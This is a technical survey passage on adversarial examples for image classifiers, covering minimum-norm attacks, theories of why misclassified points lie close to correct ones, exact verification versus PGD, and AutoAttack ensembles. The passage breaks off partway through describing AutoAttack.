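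Auto-PGD is a fixed-radius attack, but with a search over the radius it matched or beat most attacks designed to minimise the norm. In $l_1$ on ImageNet, it scored 98.0% to PDPGD's 97.3% but took three times as long. All the winning attacks adapt their step size during the run. The limit of 2,000 passes disadvantages the Carlini–Wagner attack, which normally uses far more.

The people who ran the comparison include developers of DDN, FMN, ALMA and σ-zero, so they had a stake in the results. The comparison included only six implementations in $l_0$, where σ-zero ranked first by the widest margin. But the code is public, and attacks by outsiders ranked first in $l_1$ and $l_\infty$.

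The same attack often performed very differently in different libraries. Auto-PGD in $l_1$ scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the budget before the search reached small radii. On ImageNet in $l_\infty$, another library's version scored 97.0% and the original scored 39.1%, apparently because the library used the DLR loss by default and the original used cross-entropy. Some versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack computed two gradients per step when one was enough.

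Other faults were programming errors. Foolbox's $l_0$ version of FMN could crash during projection, and a version of DeepFool in TorchAttacks could crash while processing a batch. Many implementations also return the last point of a run instead of the best one, so AttackBench itself records the best point.

### When to use a minimum-norm attack

A minimum-norm attack is the better choice when no radius has been fixed, or when the robustness ranking of two models may change with the radius. If only one radius matters, it wastes computation by continuing to shrink a perturbation that is already inside the ball, whereas a fixed-radius attack can stop at the first misclassification.

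Adversarial images found by a minimum-norm attack lie just across the decision boundary, so rounding their pixels to 256 levels can undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner repair such images by changing one pixel value at a time. DDN rounds the image at every step, so it only accepts images that are misclassified after rounding.

Running an attack for too few steps makes a model look more robust than it is. If DDN starts at a radius of 1 and shrinks it by 5% per step, it cannot get below 0.077 in 50 steps, however close the nearest error is. Shortening the Carlini–Wagner attack also leaves too few steps to find a good weight. On the hardest MNIST targets, 100 steps with a single weight succeeded on only 31.7% of images. Splitting the steps among four weights raised success to 69.9%, but the average distance was 5.01, compared with 2.54 for the full search. DDN reached every target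 in 100 steps, at an average distance of 2.60.

An average distance can hide failed attacks if it covers only the successful ones. On an undefended MNIST network, DeepFool's average of 1.97 left out the quarter of images on which it failed. Pintor and colleagues count a failure as an infinite distance and report the median. A failure also shows that something is wrong with the attack, because with no limit on the distance, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of another class.

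The starting point also matters, because FMN can stall if the loss is flat around the original image. The Brendel–Bethge attack avoids this by starting from an image of another class and following the boundary towards the original. It found slightly smaller $l_\infty$ distances than FMN on two robust MNIST networks. But in $l_0$, on one of those networks, it needed a median of 94 changed pixels, compared with five for FMN, even after a dozen runs per image with different settings and starting images.

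## Why misclassified points lie so close to correctly classified ones

A network can classify 95% of test photographs correctly and still misclassify some image within a tiny distance of almost every one of them. Researchers disagree about why. Some explanations imply that a network would need near-perfect accuracy to keep its errors farther away, while others attribute the problem to training.

### Why random noise rarely finds the errors

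As the earlier linear example showed, a deliberate attack moves the score about $\sqrt d$ times as far as random noise of the same size. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at an $l_2$ distance $r$ from an image, random noise therefore has to be about $\sqrt d\, r$ long to cross it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this in *Robustness of classifiers* and extended it to an attacker who can choose the best combination of $m$ random directions. That attacker needs a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}\; r$. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, the length is about $10r$, which may still be too small to notice.

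The result also covers curved boundaries if the curvature is small. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it. For a single random direction on a CIFAR-10 image, their proof needs balls with a radius of more than $15{,}000\,r$, so the boundary has to be almost flat. They report that the estimates closely matched trained networks, which suggests that real boundaries bend little near the images, though none of this explains why $r$ is small.

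### High dimension

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each point lies in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD restricted to the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

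On a high-dimensional sphere, any one coordinate of a random point is typically only about $1/\sqrt d$, so almost all points lie near the equator, whichever axis defines it. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the sphere. The errors are furthest from everything else if they form a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the points has to reach down to a height of $2.33/\sqrt d$, or 0.10 in 500 dimensions, and most points are close to that. For an error rate $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

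$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 600,000. The limit applies to every classifier, whatever its design. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found distances close to it whenever they could measure the error rate.

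Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalised the argument to any "concentrated" distribution, one in which nearly all inputs lie close to any set that holds half the probability. If a classifier has a constant error rate, such as 1%, concentration puts at least half of all inputs close to an error. Applying concentration again puts nearly all inputs close to that half, and therefore close to an error. Distributions with independent coordinates are concentrated, and changing on the order of $\sqrt d$ of the $d$ coordinates is enough to reach an error. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, however, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images are concentrated.

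Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for the cube $[0,1]^d$. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. With at least the following probability, a random image from that class is either an error already or within an $l_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of another label:

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

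Here $U$ is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. For an evenly spread class, $U = 1$, and the formula guarantees that more than 99.9% of images lie within a distance of 1 of a misclassified point. If a class instead fills only half the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, then $U = 2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 18, while the customary radius is 0.5. The same formula holds for $l_\infty$, where it guarantees nothing at 8/255 even if $U = 1$.

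Adding pixels does not by itself bring errors closer. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. They proved that this raises the $l_2$ limit on the best possible classifier by a factor of $b$, the same factor by which it increases the length of the images. CIFAR-10 was much more vulnerable than an enlarged MNIST with about the same number of coordinates. They suggest that this is because CIFAR-10's images are more varied, which lowers $U$.

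### Whether real images are concentrated

To test the idea on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average $l_2$ distance of 6.59 from a random digit. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% lay at an average distance of only 1.3. The distribution of digits would therefore allow errors about five times further away.

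Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. They looked for a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that contains at least 5% of the images but has few others nearby. The best one contained 5.2% of the test images, and extending it by 8/255 in every coordinate raised that to only 6.3%. A classifier that made all its errors there would be 93.7% robust, compared with 73.71% for the best network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had used more complicated shapes and got 18.1% instead of 6.3%, but it also found a large gap between real networks and the limit in most settings.

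These estimates show where errors could lie, but a real classifier may be unable to put them there. Prescott and colleagues' ideal classifier needs to know the true label of every image outside the half-space. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such estimates do not give a realistic limit because they ignore labels. Even so, the estimates are good evidence that concentration alone does not force CIFAR-10 errors to lie as close to correctly classified images as they do. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows theoretically that, on a sphere in 100 dimensions, a fairly robust classifier exists if each class occupies only a small region.

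People are another apparent counterexample. They misclassify some photographs, so if concentration were decisive, tiny changes should fool them too. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people correctly classified most of the attacked images that had fooled the network. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacker used the network's gradients, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement to attack people in the same way.

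Concentration applies to noisy copies of a single image without any assumption about photographs, because the person adding the noise chooses its distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this fact. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the copies when the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value. At least half the copies lie within an $l_2$ distance of $0.1 \times 2.33 = 0.23$ of a misclassified point, although the noise itself has a length of about 5.5 on CIFAR-10. Any model that makes occasional errors in noise must therefore have errors very close to most noisy images.

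### Boundary tilting

In the same MNIST study, Gilmer and colleagues also constructed a half-space along a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It contained only 0.01% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 0.084 from them. Errors in this half-space would almost never appear in a test on ordinary digits, even though nearly every digit is close to it.

Realistic images occupy a thin, roughly surface-like part of the space of all pixel values, often called the data manifold. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) explains adversarial examples by the position of the decision boundary relative to this manifold. The boundary can separate the classes correctly where it crosses the manifold and still run close alongside it, so a small step off the manifold crosses the boundary.

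Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary, and the data have a standard deviation of 1 in a useful direction and 0.001 in a useless one. Tilting the boundary so that the angle between its perpendicular and the useful direction grows from 9° to 81° changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data. But for a point one unit from the boundary along the useful direction, the tilt cuts the shortest distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16. If the data do not vary at all in the useless direction, the tilt changes no labels, so it cannot be detected from test accuracy.

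Tanay and Griffin attribute this closeness to overfitting. A classifier can use directions of low variance to fit a few awkward training examples. Regularisation discourages this by penalising large weights. As they strengthened the penalty on a linear classifier, its boundary approached that of the nearest centroid classifier, which picks the class with the closer average image. They also built two classes of images in which the left half was random and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, and crossing its boundary required visibly changing the right half from black to white. Linearity alone therefore does not produce adversarial examples.

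If tilting is the cause, adversarial examples should lie off the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using letters generated from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and similar changes. Because they knew how each image was generated, they could search for the valid letter closest to an adversarial example. That letter was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They found the same result with handwritten characters, although they had to approximate that manifold from neighbouring images.

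That supports tilting, but any account in which the gradient doesn't depend on the manifold predicts much the same result, because in hundreds of dimensions even a random direction is almost perpendicular to a thin manifold.

Stutz and colleagues then searched on the manifold by changing the settings that generate a letter while keeping its class fixed. They found errors there too, but these were harder to find and usually needed larger pixel changes. On handwritten characters and clothing, where they used a learned image generator, typical changes removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Tilting does not explain these errors, or the errors Gilmer and colleagues found on the concentric spheres, where their attack never left the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold examples as ordinary failures to generalise that an attacker has sought out.

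*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in the decision boundary. The gradient would then point along directions in which real images vary, so successful perturbations should look more like meaningful changes to the picture.

### Model size and training

A robust classifier has to change its output slowly as the input changes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how many parameters that requires. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $N$ the number of parameters and $\mathrm{Lip}$ the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of $l_2$ distance. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then up to constants and logarithms

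$$\mathrm{Lip} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}} .$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a smooth fit needs about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000.

The proof assumes concentrated data, so the doubt about real images applies here too. If the photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, the required number of parameters is probably lower. A large Lipschitz constant means that the output changes steeply somewhere, but not necessarily near most images. The law predicts that larger networks can be more robust, but not that training will produce a smooth one. Bartoldson and colleagues did measure lower robust loss as their networks grew.

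Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that gradient training can find a non-robust network even when robust networks exist that fit the same data. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer on data that form clusters in nearly perpendicular directions. The trained network generalises well, but a small $l_2$ perturbation can fool it, and adding parameters does not prevent this.

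Misclassified points can lie close to correctly classified ones even when the classifier is linear. For example, the data might form 100 clusters whose centres are perpendicular to each other and all have length $R$, with half the clusters in each class. A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's labels every centre correctly, but a perturbation that moves a centre slightly along all 100 directions at once can cross the boundary after a distance of $R/\sqrt{100} = 0.1R$. A classifier that picked the nearest centre would tolerate about $0.7R$.

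Gilmer and colleagues found that training tended toward fragile solutions in one of their sphere models. The model's decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and the model classified every point correctly only if each of 500 coefficients lay between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range, but the model made no errors on 20 million random points because the effects of the bad coefficients cancelled out. These effects don't cancel out when an attacker moves the input along one badly fitted axis. When Gilmer and colleagues started the model from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss but introduced errors within 1,000 steps.

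Training may not remove weaknesses that a network has from the start. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights already have adversarial examples, at any fixed depth and any width. However, an untrained network does not classify accurately, so the proof is little evidence of which weaknesses survive training.

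### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They claim that this set extends in far more directions than the set of images people would put in the class. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network's set includes exponentially many inputs that a person would reject. If its "cat" set fills most of input space, every picture of a dog is close to it.

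To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives the class a probability above 90%. They then measure dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_i$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2, and variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In $k$ dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability $2^{-k}$, so similar distances indicate a high dimension. With limited samples, this method underestimates high dimensions.

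| CIFAR-10 images, per class | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0%. An ordinary ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had a ratio above 135,000 for real descriptions and about the same for a string of gibberish.

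Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class, and the samples looked like noise. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratio was between 80 and 140 for deer, dogs and horses, and people could recognise the animals in the samples. Networks with lower-dimensional sets also required larger changes to random noise, and the distances were similar when starting from photographs.

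In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues treat the accepted set as a $k$-dimensional ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random image is $(d-k)/6$ plus a term that depends on how far the ellipsoid extends. On CIFAR-10, the first term falls from about 509 at $k = 20$ to 2 at $k = 3{,}060$. They estimate the total for a full-dimensional set at about 50, which is a distance of about 7. The usual $l_\infty$ ball of 8/255 allows an $l_2$ change of at most 1.74. The model reproduces the trend but does not explain why the errors are so close.

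The link between dimension and robustness is partly built into the method. The accepted set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network with continuous outputs, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. The participation ratio measures how the samples spread, which depends on how the researchers find them. If a slight change to the starting noise raises the probability above 90%, the sample stays almost identical to that noise, which varies equally in every direction. Closeness alone therefore produces a high ratio. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figure comes only from photographs and people would still recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph.

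Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension causes the vulnerability, but their evidence from real networks is a correlation. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. A much stronger test would be to train a network to do this, without adversarial training, and see whether it becomes robust.

### Which explanations can hold together

Boundary tilting, which describes the boundary near an image, is largely compatible with exponential misalignment, which describes the whole region behind that boundary. In both, ordinary training does little to constrain the network in directions where the images hardly vary. Frei and colleagues give a reason why training can settle on a fragile boundary even when a robust one exists, and Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that a small network may have no smooth solution to find. Tilting is also compatible with the idea that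 networks rely on fragile but predictive patterns. The flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues describe are consistent with all of these explanations.

On-manifold errors probably need a separate explanation, since they occur where the data vary. More training data and better generalisation should reduce them, but might not remove off-manifold errors.

The claim that concentration sets the present level of robustness is harder to reconcile with the others. It implies that errors can move further from correctly classified points only by becoming rarer, but adversarial training often moves them further away while making them more common. In the run by Zhao and colleagues that ended in catastrophic overfitting, the network misclassified more unmodified images when it was most robust than after its robustness collapsed.

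## Why gradient search usually finds them

If the ball around an image contains an error, a few dozen steps of PGD usually find one, even though errors can lie close to almost every image and still be hard to find. The ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and no known algorithm can always decide quickly whether it contains an error.

### Why the exact problem is hard

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off when it outputs zero. With the state of every unit fixed, the network would be linear, and a standard solver could quickly check an $l_\infty$ ball for errors that fit that pattern of states. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ patterns. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks analysed in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had only 300 units each, which allows about $10^{90}$ patterns.

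Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the solver has to make every clause true at once. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU unit can check a clause with parts $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result for a clause is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The results for $n$ clauses therefore add up to $n$ only if every clause is true. A few extra units keep the inputs very close to 0 or 1. A fast method for deciding whether the network's output can reach $n$ would thus solve 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

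The proof covers general linear conditions on inputs and outputs rather than norm balls specifically, but Croce and colleagues note that the ball problem is also hard. Both results concern worst-case networks. A network that encodes a logic puzzle may have little in common with one trained to recognise digits.

In a trained network, most units may never switch inside a small ball. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found that an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs in an MNIST network might switch within an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1. For more than 95% of the test images, their exact solver finished without trying any unit both on and off. But the training method had made this network easy to certify. A network with the same layout but trained on PGD examples had 546 units that might switch, and the solver took almost 40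 times as long.

### How close attacks come to the optimum

Exact solvers can measure what a gradient attack misses. Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured this for the Carlini–Wagner attack in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), using an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They attacked each of ten images with all nine wrong classes as targets, then used Reluplex to search for adversarial examples closer to the original images.

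On the ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 $l_\infty$ cases. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On an adversarially trained copy, Reluplex finished 81 cases, in which the attack's distance averaged 0.211 and the true minimum averaged 0.193. The average gap was about 12% on both networks, and about 6% for $l_1$ on the adversarially trained network.

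In many individual cases, the smallest adversarial perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. The attack had started in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum. Starting it from random points nearby hardly helped, but a small first step towards the true solution was enough for gradient descent to find it.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the corresponding gap for PGD at a fixed radius. They encoded the network as a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each unit that might switch. A solver then rules out whole groups of patterns at a time. The table covers four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for the radius shown. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding images that the network misclassified without an attack.

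| Radius | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was only 0.27 points too high at a radius of 0.1, but almost ten points too high at 0.4.

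PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest error was well inside the ball, and its success rate dropped sharply when that error was near the edge. Tjeng and colleagues' explanation is that the search can reach an error from a smaller share of starting points when the errors occupy only a thin outer part of the ball. They used a single random start in this analysis, so restarts would probably have found errors for some of the images PGD missed.

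The two studies are consistent, because an attack that overestimates every distance by 12% still finds an error at a fixed radius unless the closest one lies in the outer 11% of that radius. How much the attack inflates robust accuracy therefore depends on how many images have their closest error in that outer layer.

The largest network in the comparison had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. At 8/255, PGD found an error rate of 76.52%, while the exact solver proved the true rate was between 77.29% and 77.60%. The network misclassified 72.93% of the images before any modification, which partly explains why the gap looks small. Of the images it classified correctly but an attacker could make it misclassify, PGD missed about a fifth.

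These comparisons provide little evidence about large, accurate networks, because exact solvers cannot handle them. For such networks, researchers usually check an attack by running a stronger one, which may miss the same adversarial examples.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD gives the same answer wherever it starts. They took five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the $l_\infty$ ball around each image, continuing until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

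For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that PGD is close to the best possible attack that uses only gradients. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to other gradient attacks, but accepted that isolated points of much higher loss might exist.

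The experiment rules out such points only if a reasonable share of random starts leads to them. If starts in 0.003% of the ball's volume led to a higher maximum, 100,000 random starts would have a 95% chance of finding it. In high dimensions, a region can span most of the ball's width and still be too small for random starts to hit. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a box that spans 98% of the ball's width in every coordinate fills only about one part in 7.6 million of its volume. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find better solutions that random starts had missed, so the same could happen here, although their attack was different.

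Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether the attack succeeds, if the image's highest reachable loss is close to the point where the label changes. This may be why restarts still matter. In Mosbach's test on a CIFAR-10 model, described earlier, 1,000 restarts lowered robust accuracy by about four points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness.

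Linearity can explain why a run makes steady progress, but not why runs reach so many end points that are far apart and have about equally high loss. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, it would have one highest corner, and every run would end there unless some pixels had no effect.

### One step on a random network

For networks with random weights, mathematicians can prove that gradient search works. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

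$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\ w_j\cdot x),$$

whose sign is the predicted class. Each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 at random, each weight vector $w_j$ has independent normal entries with variance $1/d$, and the input is scaled to length $\sqrt d$.

Choose a failure probability $\gamma$. The theorem requires the number of units $k$ to be somewhat larger than $d$, though not exponentially large, and $d$ itself to be large enough. Then, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, one step along the gradient changes the sign of $f$, and the length of that step is at most

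$$C\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This length does not depend on $d$, while the input has length $\sqrt d$. The perturbation therefore shrinks relative to the input like $1/\sqrt d$, and an image with four times as many coordinates needs a relative change only half as large.

The proof rests on three facts:

- The output is of ordinary size, neither very large nor very small. Its $k$ terms have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a sum of about $\sqrt k$, and the factor in front brings this down to a constant.
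- The gradient also has a length of roughly constant size.
- The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$. Moving the input by $R$ changes the input of a typical unit by about $R/\sqrt d$. Since that input is usually around 1 in size, few units switch on or off.

By the same reasoning as in DeepFool, the boundary is then about $|f|/\|\nabla f\|_2$ away, which is a constant, and the gradient keeps pointing the right way over that whole distance. The third fact takes most of the technical work to prove, because Bubeck and colleagues must show that it holds in every direction. They prove it on a fine grid of points and directions, then extend it to those in between.

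Ignoring the constant, $1/\sqrt d$ is 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for ImageNet. DeepFool's average perturbation on GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, which is close to the ImageNet figure. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the theorem doesn't cover trained networks.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to many other kinds of unit, and the relative size of the perturbation again tends to zero as $d$ grows. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a version for any fixed number of layers. A single gradient step still suffices, and its relative size is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt d$, but the constant in this bound grows exponentially with depth.

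The result also fails for very deep networks. If the number of layers grows like a power of $d$, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function. Its output then has the same sign nearly everywhere, so there are no adversarial examples to find.

The proof for deeper networks needs enormous layers. With one hidden layer, the narrowest width has to exceed the 240th power of the logarithm of the largest width, ignoring constants. For a largest width of 3,072, this bound has more than 200 digits. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to make the requirement realistic, and in experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, deeper networks of ordinary size behaved the same way. More seriously, Bartlett and colleagues say they do not know whether a network stays nearly linear after training.

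### Boundaries near real images

Some attacks on trained networks work well because they assume near-linearity. A targeted attack usually tries the wrong classes with the highest logits first. If the logits are nearly linear, a better choice is the class whose logit gap is smallest relative to the length of that gap's gradient, as in DeepFool's estimate. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) chose targets this way in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, and their attack matched AutoAttack's successes on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet about five times faster. The speed is only indirect evidence of near-linearity, because AutoAttack also spends time on three other attacks.

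Direct measurements give more complicated results. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for errors around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they found the smallest perturbation they could that caused an error, then repeated the search at right angles to all the previous perturbations, up to 50 directions. They compared an ordinary network with one adversarially trained at an $l_2$ radius of 0.5. The table gives how many of the 100 images had an error within a given $l_2$ distance along the first and the tenth direction.

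| Distance | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the ordinary network, every image had errors in at least ten perpendicular directions within the usual radius of 0.5. Directions between these usually led to errors at similar distances, though in some the boundary was much further away. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples are isolated pockets. But the distances they measured in the in-between directions may be somewhat too short, because they left out directions that would have pushed pixels beyond black or white before reaching the boundary. For the ordinary network, this could exclude more than half of the in-between directions.

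The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so every direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. Errors along the second and later directions therefore mean that the boundary curves or that the boundary with another class is nearby. Both seem to happen. The boundary curved more within the directions the attack had found than within random ones, and a slice through the space around one image contained several wrong classes.

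This agrees with Fawzi and colleagues, who found that boundaries are almost flat in random directions. The curvature is concentrated in a few directions, which are the ones that matter to an attacker. If errors lie in dozens of perpendicular directions at similar distances, runs from different starting points can end far apart and still reach similar losses, which may explain the restart experiment. The search is also easier because it does not have to find one particular direction.

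Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the inputs and flattened it, which would make the gradient more reliable over a given distance. But the attack also has to move an input further before the classifier misclassifies it.

### Smooth gradients and robustness

It is hard to tell whether a model is robust from how well-behaved the search is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One was trained adversarially at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1 and another at 0.2. The paper's main argument is that the attack's loss rose along similar curves on both, ending at an average of 0.388 on the first and 0.440 on the second, although the first had a robust accuracy of 8.35% and the second 68.24%.

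That comparison is misleading because the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar loss curves.

The paper's gradient measurements support its title better. At a radius of 0.1, the cosine between gradients at successive steps began at 0.76 on the first network and 0.20 on the second, so the gradient turned much more sharply on the second. Yet the two networks were about equally robust at that radius. These results cover one small design on one dataset, and a stronger attack than 20-step PGD might reveal a difference in their robustness.

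### Where the search breaks down

Gradient search needs a useful slope at the starting point. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, found that this slope could disappear when they kept training networks well past their best test loss. Away from the decision boundary, the gradient of the loss became extremely small, and the computer often rounded it to zero. FGSM then became much less effective at finding the boundary from points that were not close to the training data. A loss that does not flatten out as confidence rises may be part of the remedy, as with the very confident models discussed earlier.

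The gradient can also change direction before the attack reaches an error, as in catastrophic overfitting. Bubeck and colleagues note that theory does not yet explain why some adversarially trained networks resist single-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones.

The results of Tjeng and colleagues suggest that a developer could exploit PGD's weakness near the edge of the ball by training a network so that as many of its errors as possible lie just inside the chosen radius. PGD would miss many of them, so the network would look robust, but an exact solver or an attack with a slightly larger radius would find them. Other defences make the gradient itself misleading, sometimes without their designers noticing.

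## Measuring robustness with several attacks together

One attack can miss errors that another finds, so testers usually run several and keep the model's worst result for each image. Suppose a tester runs three attacks on five images that the model classifies correctly without an attack.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
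| 2 | error | correct | correct | error |
| 3 | correct | error | correct | error |
| 4 | error | error | correct | error |
| 5 | correct | correct | error | error |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The attacks found errors in the ball for four of the five images, so the model's worst-case accuracy on these images cannot exceed 20%. The average accuracy over the three attacks is 67%, and adding an attack that finds no errors would raise it. If accuracy is instead computed from the worst result for each image, adding attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Attack C is the weakest of the three, but it lowers the final figure from 40% to 20% because it finds the one error that A and B both miss.

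With minimum-norm attacks, the same rule means keeping the smallest distance that any attack finds for each image.

### The four members of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein put AutoAttack together in 2020 so that a test would no longer depend on how well the tester tuned the attack. All its settings are fixed. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the previous ones:

1. Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, runs once for 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss.
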